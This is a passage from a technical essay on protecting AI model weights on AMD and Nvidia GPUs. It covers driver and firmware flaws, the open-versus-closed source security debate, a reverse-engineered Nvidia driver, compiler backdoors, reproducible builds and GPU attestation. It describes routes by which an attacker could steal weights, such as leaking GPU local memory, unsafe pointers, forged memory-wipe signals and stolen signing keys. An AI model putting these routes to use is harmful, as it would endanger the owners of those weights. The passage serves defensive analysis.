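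That is probably right, but Quarkslab's work is a reason to be careful with this type of flaw. The null pointer in Nvidia's module would also have caused only a crash by itself, but the way another part of the driver behaved after the crash made it serious. Anyone can check AMD's driver for the same problem by reading the code to see what happens when a thread dies halfway through an operation.

AMD fixed the flaw on nine Instinct models, from the MI210 to the MI355X, on 15 July and published it on 8 September, a much shorter gap than for most of the 28. Arghire reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that AMD still expected then to patch its embedded processors in October. On 6 October, AMD removed those processors from its list of affected products because the flaw didn't affect them.

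Also on 6 October, AMD disclosed a more worrying flaw in RCCL, the open library that moves data between GPUs. CIRCL records it as CVE-2026-43598. RCCL didn't properly check some of its input, so an attacker who was on a nearby network, or who already controlled a process in a multi-GPU job, could make it follow a pointer of their choosing. AMD says this might let the attacker run code. That code could read the weights directly, because RCCL runs inside the serving process.

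AMD rates the RCCL flaw 7.7. It affects the same nine Instinct models, and ROCm 7.14 fixes it. The record doesn't name a finder. This flaw is a good example of why we can't infer much about the safety of the rest of the open code from the four driver flaws that outsiders found. RCCL's source code was public the whole time, and an unsafe pointer in code that handles network data is one of the first things an auditor would look for.

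AMD rates CVE-2026-0481 at 9.2 out of 10, the highest score of any flaw here, but it matters much less for weights than the flaw in RCCL. It affects the Device Metrics Exporter, a ROCm tool that reports on the state of GPUs. The tool accepted connections from any network address, so a remote attacker could change a GPU's settings and disable it, but AMD doesn't expect the attacker to be able to read any data. A weight owner who goes through bulletins in order of severity would deal with this flaw before the one in RCCL.

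Nvidia has had similar problems above the driver. In September 2026, it fixed two serious flaws in Triton, its server software for running models. Arghire reports that one could expose information.

### LeftoverLocals and the cleaner shader

An older flaw shows that a leak can go unnoticed even when the driver is open. In January 2024, AMD confirmed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits had reported. Each GPU core has a small, fast local memory where programs keep values they are working on. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the GPU didn't clear this memory sufficiently, so one program could read what another had left there, even another user's program. Trail of Bits did not find Nvidia's GPUs affected, although Nvidia published less of its software.

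To multiply a large matrix, a GPU program copies small pieces of it into local memory. A spy program could therefore read fragments of the weights, or of the text a user had sent to the model. Stealing the whole 117-megabyte block this way would take a great many reads, and the attacker would still have to put the pieces in order.

Readers of AMD's driver understandably missed this. Auditors usually look for code that does something wrong, but here no code cleared the memory. Such a leak is easier to find by running two programs on the GPU and checking whether one can read the other's data, which doesn't require source code.

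AMD's fix is a new operating mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the registers between them. The mode is off until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that normally run several processes at once. On a server that gives each GPU to a single process, the mode would reduce speed only slightly, but it would also add little protection, because no other process is there to read the model's data.

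AMD was slow to fix the flaw across its products. In May 2024 it released an update for the MI300X that protects virtual machines from each other, but it did not release the equivalent for the MI210 until June 2025. As of July 2025, AMD planned to release the Windows fix for its Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 cards that October, 21 months after confirming the flaw.

On Linux, a small GPU program called the cleaner shader wipes local memory and the registers. Phoronix's *Linux 6.16 Extends Cleaner Shader Support To More AMD CDNA/GFX9 GPUs* reported in June 2025 that the driver already had one for the MI300 series and that AMD had added support for older accelerators, back to the MI50. The MI350 series was still missing, though Phoronix expected it to follow soon. Operators with MI350 GPUs can check their kernel version's source for the shader, and then need to make sure the mode is on.

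## Whether secret code hinders attackers more than auditors

Publishing source code lets researchers find and report flaws, but it also lets attackers find them and keep them secret. Vendors of closed software have long argued that publication mainly helps attackers, while open-source developers argue that it mainly helps the people who find and fix bugs. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under reasonable assumptions, it helps attackers and defenders equally. He used a model of how testing makes software more reliable, and its assumptions are a good guide to where GPU software might favour one side.

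### Why openness can cancel out

Anderson started from a rule that engineers of safety-critical software already knew. If a large system has to average 100,000 hours between failures, its developers must test it for at least that long.

Testing gets slower because the easy bugs go first. Suppose each bug has a failure rate r, the number of times per hour that random testing would trigger it. The chance that nobody has found the bug after t hours is e^(−rt), so on average it still adds r·e^(−rt) to the system's failure rate. That amount is largest when r equals 1/t, where it comes to about 0.37/t. Testers have probably found the bugs with much higher rates already, and bugs with much lower rates hardly ever cause a failure. In a large system whose bugs have many different rates, the failure rate E after t hours of testing is roughly

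E ≈ K/t

where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Twice the testing gives half the failure rate.

The same formula works for security if a "failure" means that someone breaks a security rule, for example by reading another program's GPU memory. An attacker who searches the same way the testers do then needs t/K hours on average to find a flaw.

If K = 5 and testing has lasted 10,000 hours, both invented figures, the failure rate is 5/10,000, or one failure every 2,000 hours, so the attacker needs about that long. Suppose a person without the source takes seven times as long to find any given bug. Anderson calls this factor λ and also uses seven as an example. A bug that took ten minutes to find with the source would then take 70 minutes without it.

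| Who has the source? | Value of the defenders' 10,000 hours, in hours of testing without source | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,000 | 2,000 hours |
| Defenders and attackers | 70,000 | 2,000 hours |
| Only defenders | 70,000 | 14,000 hours |
| Only attackers | 10,000 | About 286 hours |

With the source, the defenders remove so many more bugs that finding the next one without the source would take 14,000 hours. The attacker also has the source and works seven times faster, so the search takes 2,000 hours again. The two factors of seven cancel, as they would for any other value of λ.

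Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalled that this result caused consternation because some misread it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He had meant it as a baseline, so the useful question for any real system is what breaks the symmetry between attackers and defenders.

### Who does the testing?

The third row of the table contains the vendor's best argument for secrecy. AMD's engineers can test the PSP's code using the source, while attackers have to work from the binary.

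Anderson didn't expect such a lead to last, because users soon test a popular product far more than its makers do. Suppose 50 engineers with the source test a product for 2,000 hours each, and λ is as high as 100. Their work equals 10 million hours of testing without source. If 20,000 outsiders then test the product, they match that total after 500 hours each.

I doubt this works for GPU firmware, though, and the reason is the kind of bug that matters.

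Users who run ordinary programs will notice a bug that crashes the GPU, but not one that would let a stranger's program read their memory. LeftoverLocals, for example, had no visible symptom. Of the 23 flaws that AMD listed in the closed parts of its accelerators, AMD's own staff found 20. That count leaves out flaws that attackers found and kept secret, but it suggests that most of the useful testing comes from people who have the source, in which case secrecy does slow attackers down.

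Publishing the firmware's source would therefore help defenders only if it attracted many new testers. In the example, attackers need 14,000 hours while only the vendor has the source. If everyone had it, defenders would have to put in 70,000 hours in total for attackers to still need 14,000. Outsiders would have to contribute 60,000 of those hours, six times as many as the vendor.

Anderson points out that being open to scrutiny doesn't make code safer unless people actually examine it. He compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can all ride to one bank while the sheriff has to defend every town. Volunteers mostly fix whatever annoys them, so he doubts that they would study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as an enemy government might. AMD's GPU code has had a similar problem, and RCCL's unsafe pointer is an example.

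AI companies have better reasons than volunteers to look for flaws in amdgpu, because they could lose a model to one. But when one company pays for an audit, they all benefit. Anderson cites work by the economist Hal Varian on systems whose safety depends on everyone's combined effort. In these systems, each participant does less than would be best for the group, although the total effort still grows as more people join.

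The symmetry also depends on defenders having tested enough to remove a good share of the bugs. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker can use any of them and finds one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has a 0.1 percent chance of having found that bug first.

If publication makes both the attacker and the defender seven times faster, the attacker needs 143 hours and the defender's chance rises to only 0.7 percent, so the source helps the attacker more. Nobody outside AMD can say how close its firmware is to this extreme, but AMD was still disclosing new accelerator flaws in May 2026, so its engineers still had flaws to find.

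### Bugs that people have found but not removed

In the model, a bug is fixed as soon as a tester finds it, but real vendors take longer. Anderson mentions a study of IBM's mainframe software in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. His own team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

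Publishing a fix to an open driver mostly endangers operators who are slow to update. A fix to amdkfd appears in the public kernel log, where an attacker can see which check was missing and try the flaw on servers that still run the old version. Operators can read the same fix and compile it that day, so those who update quickly benefit from its publication.

Even the most careful operator has to wait for the vendor to fix signed firmware, while an attacker who finds a flaw can use it immediately. So an hour of outside auditing is worth less than an hour of attacking until AMD or Nvidia ships the fix. In the worst case, a vendor publishes the source, outsiders report dozens of bugs, and none of the fixes reaches a server for months. Attackers in the example would then need 2,000 hours instead of 14,000, no matter how many hours outsiders had spent auditing.

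This is a real argument against publishing firmware source and changing nothing else, but it is weaker if the vendor also promises to sign fixes quickly. Anderson thought vendors needed some pressure to fix bugs quickly, because many kept quiet about them until the threat of publicity forced them to act.

### What outsiders can learn about Nvidia's closed library

The value of secrecy also depends on λ. If people can learn almost as much from a binary as from the source, a vendor that hides its source gives up outside help for little protection.

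Yan and colleagues' work on Nvidia's closed CUDA driver library shows some of what outsiders can learn without the source code. They used their false doorbell to capture the library's commands on an A40, a data-centre GPU, under CUDA 11.8 and then CUDA 13.0.

They found that the library copies data to the GPU in two ways. For transfers of 24 kilobytes or more, it gives the source and destination addresses to a copy engine. For smaller transfers, it puts the data in the command buffer, and the GPU's compute engine writes it to the destination. The 24-kilobyte threshold applied to their machine and may differ on others.

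The 117-megabyte block from the earlier example would go through a copy engine. But models also contain small vectors of weights, and one with 4,096 values at two bytes each takes up 8 kilobytes. The library would place those weights in the command buffer, which was in host memory on the test machine. An auditor who checked only the copy engines' addresses would miss them.

Yan and colleagues also bypassed the library's copy function. They wrote their own commands into the library's buffers and rang the doorbell themselves, which let them time the hardware directly. The compute engine took about 24 nanoseconds to start a small transfer, and the copy engine took about 500. Malicious code inside a serving process could presumably submit its own commands too, and a monitor that only logs CUDA calls would miss them.

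They made less progress with CUDA Graphs, a feature that lets a program prepare a sequence of GPU operations once and then launch it repeatedly. This suits inference, which runs the same steps for every piece of text. Launching a chain of 2,000 small GPU programs took 45,476 bytes of commands with CUDA 11.8, but only 2,216 bytes and a single write to the doorbell with CUDA 13.0.

That is about one byte per program, but a single command word takes four bytes, so the launch commands can't describe each program separately. Most of the description must reach the GPU some other way, probably in an earlier upload step. Many of the commands also have internal Nvidia names with no public explanation. The authors chose not to guess what these names mean, so they could not fully explain what the library sent, although they could measure how much it sent.

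Their method depends on the kernel module and header files that Nvidia published, so it doesn't show what outsiders could do with a completely closed stack. Other researchers have used the same published code both to defend and to attack, roughly as Anderson's model predicts. Yan and colleagues list one project that examines the driver's records for signs of malicious GPU activity, and another that attacks MIG, Nvidia's feature for dividing a GPU into isolated parts.

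Nvidia also helps some outsiders. David Airlie, an engineer at Red Hat, works on NVK, an open-source replacement for Nvidia's closed Vulkan graphics library. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Has Been Supplying NDA'ed Docs To Red Hat For Helping NVK* quotes him as saying that Nvidia provided a lot of information under a confidentiality agreement, and that he used it to add support for Blackwell GPUs. Anyone can read the code he wrote, but an auditor can't check it against the confidential documents.

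### nvdriver, a kernel module rebuilt with AI

In late 2026, Eric Hartford, the founder of QuixiAI, made a more ambitious attempt to get past Nvidia's closed code. He released nvdriver, a replacement, written mostly in Rust, for Nvidia's main kernel module. CNews' *Новую видеокарту покупать не нужно. Написан драйвер, отключающий все ограничения Nvidia* (2026) dates the first version to 29 November. The second followed within days.

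Hartford owned a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017 that is too old for Nvidia's open modules. According to HeadTopics' *NVDRIVER*, a summary of a ComputerBase report, he used AI and a reverse-engineering framework called REA to examine version 580.178.04 of Nvidia's proprietary driver.

nvdriver replaces only one file, nvidia.ko. Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks* quotes the project's documentation, which says that nvdriver works with Nvidia's unmodified CUDA libraries and with the other kernel modules that Nvidia supplies. The serving process would therefore still contain all of Nvidia's closed libraries, with full access to the weights.

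The headline performance figures are weak evidence of the new code's quality. With nvdriver, Hartford measured memory bandwidth of about 1,042 gigabytes a second on a V100, 26.8 percent more than the 822 with Nvidia's driver. But nvdriver also ran the memory at 1,107 megahertz, 26.2 percent faster than the usual 877.5. At the normal speed, the gain shrank to 1.2 percent, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidias Linux-Treiber*, which summarises a report by the magazine PCGH. Nvidia's driver remained faster at generating text.

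Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* notes that nobody has independently verified the performance claims. Gerke reports in *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen* that Hartford has since turned the faster memory setting off by default because some systems became unstable. One user ran CUDA tests successfully on a GeForce RTX 4090, while other cards crashed the whole machine.

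For security, it matters more that the driver runs at all. According to the project, it passed CUDA tests and ran PyTorch on a server with eight V100s. If so, Hartford had recovered enough of the closed module's behaviour for Nvidia's own libraries to work with it.

### How much came from the closed binary?

Hartford's nvdriver is strong evidence about how well secrecy protects a binary if he recovered the design from the binary alone, but it shows very little if he mainly translated Nvidia's published C code into Rust.

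Accounts of how nvdriver was made differ somewhat. Tom's Hardware calls it a clean-room implementation, meaning original work rather than a decompilation or adaptation of Nvidia's software. The project's own text, as reposted in *Turbocharge Your Nvidia GPU*, also uses the term "clean-room" but adds that the developers "systematically reverse-engineered NVIDIA's closed-source kernel binary". Both could be true, because in a traditional clean-room project one team studies the original and writes a description, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from that description. None of the accounts describes such a division, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI model, which may have seen Nvidia's published modules in training.

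The V100 is the best evidence that the binary contributed something important. It has no GSP, so it depends on the CPU version of the resource manager, which Nvidia never published. To get a V100 running, Hartford must have learned the steps from the closed module or another source, such as Nouveau, an older community driver.

But he could get some of what he needed from the published code instead of the binary. NVIDIA builds its open and closed modules from the same source code, so the published part shows the names of functions, the layout of data structures and the format of the requests that CUDA sends. Someone who knows these can read the closed module much faster.

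For Turing and later GPUs, nvdriver is even weaker evidence, because support for them could come almost entirely from the published modules and nvdriver has had little testing on them.

nvdriver shows that one developer with AI tools can rebuild a large closed driver when much of a closely related driver is public. It doesn't show that he could do the same with the GSP firmware, which nvdriver loads unchanged, or with AMD's MEC firmware. Outsiders can read the driver code that communicates with the MEC firmware, but no related version of the firmware itself.

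It also isn't an audit of Nvidia's module. A rebuilt driver can pass every test without containing the original's security flaws, and it can have new flaws of its own. Reading all of nvdriver and finding it safe would therefore prove nothing about Nvidia's code.

The project did list things that Nvidia's closed module allegedly does without disclosure to customers. *Turbocharge Your Nvidia GPU* says the module blocks direct transfers between consumer GPUs, checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, and slows down unlicensed virtual GPUs after 20 minutes. None of these is a security flaw, but they suggest that Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep the code closed, regardless of how secrecy affects security. Anderson similarly wrote in 2002 that security for a vendor often means protecting its market.

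Removing these limits could even make weights easier to steal. nvdriver lets other devices, such as network cards, read GPU memory directly on any GPU model that can support it. By default, it also makes all of a GPU's memory visible to the CPU, whereas Nvidia's driver shows a consumer card's memory through a 256-megabyte window. These features can help speed, but an operator who turns them on has to secure more routes to the weights.

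### What AI does to the advantage of secrecy

AI tools speed up work on both source code and binaries, but they probably lower Anderson's λ because they help more with the tedious work that binaries require. Before looking for a flaw in a binary, an analyst has to work out what thousands of unnamed functions do and name them, while source code provides that information from the start.

If AI made people with the source ten times faster and people with only the binary 35 times faster, the λ of seven used in the table would fall to two. If the vendor then repeated its 10,000 hours of testing with the new tools, an attacker with the binary would need about 4,000 hours, compared with 14,000 before. If the vendor relied on its old testing and only the attacker used AI, the attacker would need 400 hours.

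The figures 4,000 and 400 are again invented, but any similar values would also differ widely. Code that a vendor tested thoroughly in 2022 gets less safe every year unless the vendor tests it again. AMD and Nvidia can retest their own firmware, and probably do, but a customer can't tell how often or how well.

Owners of closed GPUs can also use AI to analyze the binaries, but they gain less than attackers do. The signature check stops them from fixing the flaws they find, and they can't tolerate the AI's mistakes as easily. If an AI model suggests ten flaws in a firmware file and nine don't exist, an attacker can try all ten and keep the one that works. An auditor needs to know that the model hasn't missed any flaws, and trying the ten suggestions can't show that.

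Auditors are better off with open code. AI can review amdkfd's source after every change, the operator can compile a fix without asking AMD, and outsiders can share what they find. According to HeadTopics, Hartford accepted the first patches from other developers within two days of releasing nvdriver. Fast patches aren't necessarily careful ones, though, and a driver that protects valuable weights needs slower review than an experiment does.

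Nvidia's modules would make a good test of this. In 2002, Anderson wished for a study of software that exists in both an open and a restricted version, and Nvidia now ships such software. A researcher could give the source of one module to half of a group of analysts, or AI models, and only the stripped binary to the other half. Comparing how long each half took to find the same known flaws would give a measured value of λ to replace the guess of seven.

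### When thieves have the source

Closed source code sometimes leaks. In March 2020, AMD said that someone had contacted it in December 2019, claiming to have test files for some of its current and future graphics products. Some of the files had appeared online. Press reports described the files as source code for AMD's Navi GPUs. AMD said it didn't consider the stolen material core to the security of its products.

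Nvidia suffered a larger theft in February 2022, when a group called Lapsus$ broke into its network and began publishing what it had stolen, including source code. Nvidia confirmed that it had lost employee credentials and proprietary information. The group demanded, among other things, that Nvidia make its GPU drivers open source. Nvidia published its kernel modules that May, but since 2021 it had been shipping the GSP firmware they depend on, so it had almost certainly planned the release before the theft.

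Theft of the source code helps attackers but not customers. In the example, an attacker needs 14,000 hours while the source stays secret. A thief who has the source needs 2,000, the same as if the vendor had published it. But the vendor gets none of the outside testing that publication might have brought, because honest researchers have good legal reasons not to touch stolen code. Customers can't use the stolen code to audit their own GPUs either.

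A weight owner who relies on GPU firmware staying secret therefore also relies on the vendor's network security for as long as the GPUs are in use. The two known thefts came to light because the thieves wanted attention, but an intelligence service that copied the same files would have strong reason to conceal the theft.

The Nvidia theft also included two certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's own programs. Nvidia signs GPU firmware with different keys, and there is no sign that the thieves got those. Losing them would have been much worse than losing the source code, because an attacker who has them doesn't need to find a flaw. The attacker could write firmware that copies the weights, and the GPU would accept it as genuine.

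## Tying audited code to the code that runs

An audit of amdkfd or Nvidia's open kernel modules covers only source code. To apply the findings to a server in somebody else's data centre, the weights' owner has to verify that a binary was compiled from the audited source, and that the server loaded this binary and nothing else. The vendor's signature can't replace these steps, because it doesn't show which source or compiler produced the binary.

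### A back door that no source code contains

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how to hide a back door from someone who reads every line of source code.

His example was the program that checks passwords at login. An attacker changes the C compiler so that, whenever it compiles this program, it adds a second password that only the attacker knows. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change. The attacker therefore adds another change, which makes the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiles its own source. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the original source. Both programs now have clean source code, but every compiler built with the infected binary inherits the back door.

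A weight thief's obvious target would be the amdkfd function that adds memory to a program's page tables. An infected compiler could add a few instructions that map the same pages into a second program. GCC usually compiles the Linux kernel, and AMD's fork of LLVM compiles ROCm's GPU programs, so an auditor has to worry about both compilers. With Nvidia's ptxas, the attacker could skip the second half of Thompson's trick, in which the compiler reinfects new copies of itself built from clean source, because nobody outside Nvidia can read the ptxas source.

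Attackers rarely need anything so elaborate. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds put a program on its build machine that replaced a source file during compilation and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to customers as an update.

A reproducible build is a good defence against that simpler attack. If SolarWinds had compiled the same source on a second, clean machine, the two binaries would have differed. But a reproducible build doesn't defeat Thompson's attack, because two people who use the same infected compiler will get identical binaries, each with the back door.

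David A. Wheeler proposed a test for compromised compilers in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the final binary should match the one that the suspect produces from its own source. An attacker could pass the test only by infecting both compilers in a compatible way. The test requires the suspect compiler's source, so anyone could try it on AMD's LLVM fork, but only Nvidia could try it on ptxas.

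### Rebuilding amdgpu, ROCm and Nvidia's modules

Neither AMD nor Nvidia appears to promise bit-for-bit reproducible builds of its GPU software, and no outsider seems to have published a rebuild that matches either company's binaries. How much this matters depends on the layer of the software stack.

Matching a binary to its source matters least for amdgpu, because AMD's driver package for Linux distributions contains source code and compiles it on the operator's machine, so there is no AMD binary to match. Operators may still want to compare their builds with each other's. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, a kernel build records the time, the user's name and the machine's name, and it can generate a new key each time to sign the modules. These change the binary without changing what the driver does. Two teams that fix these values and use the same source, settings and compiler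 should get the same amdgpu module.

An outsider would probably need Nvidia's exact compiler and settings to build open modules that match the precompiled ones in Nvidia's installer. Operators who build and install the modules themselves don't need a match.

ROCm is harder to match to audited source because it is large and most operators install packages built on AMD's machines. Debian volunteers test whether the distribution's packages, which include parts of ROCm, build reproducibly. A match helps operators who run Debian's packages, but it doesn't cover AMD's. An owner with very valuable weights could have two teams compile the libraries separately, compare the results and install only what matches. Owners can't do this for cuBLAS or the CUDA driver library because Nvidia doesn't publish their source.

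### What an Nvidia GPU reports about itself

Once the owner accepts a binary, they need evidence that the remote server is running it. Confidential computing provides this evidence in two parts.

The CPU signs a report on the starting contents of the protected virtual machine. The kernel driver runs inside that machine, so the owner can build an audited module into the machine's image and have the CPU's report cover it, provided the image blocks other modules from loading later. The GPU signs a separate report on its own firmware and settings. That report can't cover the kernel module, because the GPU has no access to the virtual machine's private memory.

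Gu and colleagues traced the second report on an H100. Each GPU carries a unique identity key, which the factory burns into the chip. At start-up, the GPU mixes a secret from the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive another key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. A program inside the virtual machine, the verifier, then goes through these steps:

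1. It collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the kernel driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
2. It asks an online service at Nvidia whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It requests the signed report, which has 64 records. Each holds a hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware on the card.
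4. It downloads Nvidia's signed reference files for those two versions and compares the 64 hashes with the allowed values.

If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work.

Nvidia signs the firmware, issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and supplies the reference values. This arrangement protects the owner well against a dishonest cloud provider, but it provides no independent check on Nvidia or on an intruder who controls Nvidia's keys.

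Outsiders can't be sure which processor produces the report. Nvidia's engineers said in a conference talk that the FSP does, while the company's patents describe another security processor, SEC2, doing it. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved the function between designs. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since the owner has to trust both processors.

Measurements can fail to match even when nobody has tampered with the GPU. Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working, which changes their measurements. According to Nvidia, drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise this change as legitimate, so attestation fails. An operator who sees such failures regularly may start to ignore them and miss a real attack. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS and driver, and the status of the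 reference files for each.

### Six paths between CPU and GPU

Attestation happens before the weights arrive. Gu and colleagues also examined what happens afterwards, when data must cross from the virtual machine to the GPU through memory that a hostile host can read and alter.

The researchers began with the GPU's control registers, which the host can normally use to reconfigure the GPU. Confidential computing enables a filter that hides most of them. The researchers read all 16 megabytes of the register space in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With the filter off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value. With it on, 1,042 positions still did, and almost all the others returned zero. Nvidia doesn't publish specifications for these registers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 would help an attacker.

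To follow the data itself, they read the source of Nvidia's open kernel modules, added code that recorded each transfer, and inspected the shared memory from the host's side. They found six paths:

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host might still learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Requests from the kernel module, and the replies | Headers and queue positions; it might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
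| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of data for the driver | Rough size of a transfer, from its timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | When the GPU logs a new fault |
| Unified memory | Page copies and page-table updates | Queue positions and completion signals in the set-up channel |
| Memory wiping | Commands to clear freed memory | The commands themselves; it might forge the signal that a wipe is complete |
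| CUDA | Weights, GPU programs and their arguments | Unknown |

The first path leaks because the kernel module encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding queue in plaintext, including a table of the queue's physical addresses. The table's first entry is the table's own address, so a hostile host can find the table by checking the start of each 4,096-byte page in memory for that page's own address. It can then locate every command, see which are active and often guess their type from their length.

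The wiping path matters more for weights, since it clears GPU memory after use. SEC2 checks a signature on each wiping command, so the host can't change what gets wiped. But SEC2 can only decrypt data, so it sends its completion signal back unprotected. A host that forged this signal might cause the driver to treat memory as cleared when it wasn't. Gu and colleagues raise the possibility of tampering but don't describe carrying it out. They noticed that newer drivers create an encryption key for the wiping channel but don't yet use it, so Nvidia may plan to encrypt the commands.

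None of the leaks on the first five paths exposed a model's weights, which travel on the sixth. Gu and colleagues could not fully trace that path because the CUDA libraries are closed. They substituted a modified copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, and saw the CUDA driver library fetch keys for SEC2 and for the GPU's copy engines. The 117-megabyte block from the earlier example would presumably leave the virtual machine encrypted under one of the copy-engine keys, and a copy engine would decrypt it inside protected GPU memory. They call their account of this path speculation.

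Small vectors of weights may travel in the command buffer instead, as Yan and colleagues found on an older GPU. An owner can't tell from the kernel modules' source whether the library encrypts these vectors as reliably as large blocks.

The tests also covered only one GPU at a time. For larger models, Nvidia's release notes (2025) list a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs. It encrypts PCIe traffic, but Gu and colleagues report that it leaves the faster links between the GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed. They expected Nvidia to add encryption for those links with Blackwell.

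### A matching hash of an unread program

Through attestation, an owner can check that a GPU runs the exact GSP firmware that Nvidia released, but not what that firmware does. If Nvidia's binary copied weights to the host under some secret condition, every GPU with that binary would return the same correct hash, and the verifier would accept it.

Attestation does not reveal honest mistakes either. One of the virtual machines in Gu and colleagues' experiments ran driver version 570.86.15, the version in which Quarkslab combined two flaws to take over a laptop. An attestation could have correctly identified every component in that virtual machine and its GPU while the kernel module still contained both flaws. Somebody had to read or test the code for the owner to learn of them.

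Attestation therefore becomes more useful as more of the measured code is open to inspection. An auditor can trace a hash of open code to a source tree they have read and rebuilt, but can trace a hash of Nvidia's closed GSP firmware only to a file.

### What AMD offers on Instinct GPUs

Auditors can read more of AMD's stack than Nvidia's, so a good attestation system would be more useful on AMD's GPUs. But there is little public evidence that AMD has one, and the evidence varies by GPU generation.

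The clearest sign that MI300-series GPUs can report their firmware is a driver command that requests firmware records from the PSP. A remote owner would also need a signature traceable to a particular GPU, and it isn't clear that the MI300X provides one.

AMD makes stronger claims for the MI350P, a newer member of the MI350 family. It advertises secure boot, secure updates and recovery, encrypted GPU communication, and identity and attestation through DICE. DICE is an industry standard in which a device derives its keys from a built-in secret and a hash of the code it is about to run, so changed firmware produces different keys, much as on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD also suggests pairing the card with its EPYC 9005 processors for "Confidential AI using AMD SEV".

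These bullet points come from a marketing document and omit important details. "Encrypted GPU communication" could mean the link to the CPU, the links between GPUs, or both. An attestation report would also prove little unless the buyer knew which firmware the GPU measures and where to get the correct values. The MI300X and MI355X may not have the MI350P's features. AMD has since added the MI400 series, and it is also unclear what those GPUs can attest.

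AMD's general page on confidential computing describes it as protecting data while the CPU processes it, and names no Instinct GPU. AMD presents extending this protection to AI accelerators as an industry-wide challenge, to be met with a shared protocol called TDISP. It has built the CPU's half under the name SEV-TIO, but the GPU has to support the protocol too. According to AMD, a virtual machine can use SEV-TIO to retrieve a device's identity and configuration, decide whether to trust the device, and then give it direct access to private memory.

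Nvidia hasn't finished this step either. Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell still moved encrypted data through shared memory as of driver version 590, and that Linux first gained support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication in February 2026. But the older shared-memory method already works, often on servers with AMD processors. Gu and colleagues used a server with AMD EPYC processors, and Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes one with two EPYC 9555 processors and eight Nvidia GPUs.

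That template also shows the risk of loose version checks. It requires SEV firmware "1.55+", which allows many binaries. The source code that AMD published for version 1.55.25 seems to match, but it is for Genoa processors. The template labels the EPYC 9555 as Genoa, although that chip belongs to the later 9005 series, so an owner who relied on the label could audit firmware for the wrong processor.

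The owner of weights on rented MI355X GPUs might read the driver and libraries, compile them, and have the CPU attest to the result. The weights would then pass to a GPU that may be unable to prove which firmware it is running. On an H100, the owner can check the firmware's hash remotely but can't read the firmware or the libraries that handle the weights. So although the owner can read more of AMD's stack, they may be able to verify less about what is running. This is a smaller problem for a company that owns its servers and trusts the people who run them, because it can at least control which firmware files it installs.

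### Public logs of released binaries

A vendor that won't publish its source code can still publish a record of every binary it signs, which prevents it from secretly giving one customer a special version.

A log of this kind usually stores a hash of each release in a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one root hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that a log of about a million releases contains a particular binary, the operator has to supply only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. Customers can compare roots to make sure they all see the same log.

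Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind Apple Intelligence. It publishes measurements of its server software in an append-only log, and Apple devices send data only to servers whose attested software is listed there.

Neither AMD nor Nvidia appears to run a comparable log for GPU firmware. Nvidia's reference files partly serve the same purpose, but the verifier gets them from Nvidia's own service, which could in principle give one customer a different file. The public history of linux-firmware serves a similar purpose for AMD's firmware files on disk, but a remote owner still needs attestation to learn which of those files a GPU has loaded.

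A log also doesn't replace an audit. If AMD shipped the same flawed PSP firmware to everyone, it would appear in the log as an ordinary release. After someone found the flaw, the log would help owners identify exactly which releases contained it.

### Private reviews with a public hash

The alternative is to let a few outsiders read the source in confidence. The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre companies share hardware designs, set out a procedure for this in its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023).

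The vendor chooses an approved security company, and the two agree on what to examine. The reviewers read the source of the firmware and of the fixed boot code, mostly by hand. They look for problems such as ways around secure boot, leftover debug access and memory errors. The vendor fixes what they find, and the reviewers check the fixes. They then write a detailed report, which normally stays private, and a short one for publication. The reviewers sign the short report, which lists the vulnerabilities with severity scores and identifies the firmware by its hash.

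An owner can compare this hash with the one from the GPU's attestation, if the two cover the same data. A match would show that independent experts had examined this release of the closed firmware. The owner also needs to know whether the reviewers compiled the source themselves. If they took the hash from the vendor, a compromised build machine could still have made the binary on the GPU differ from the source they read.

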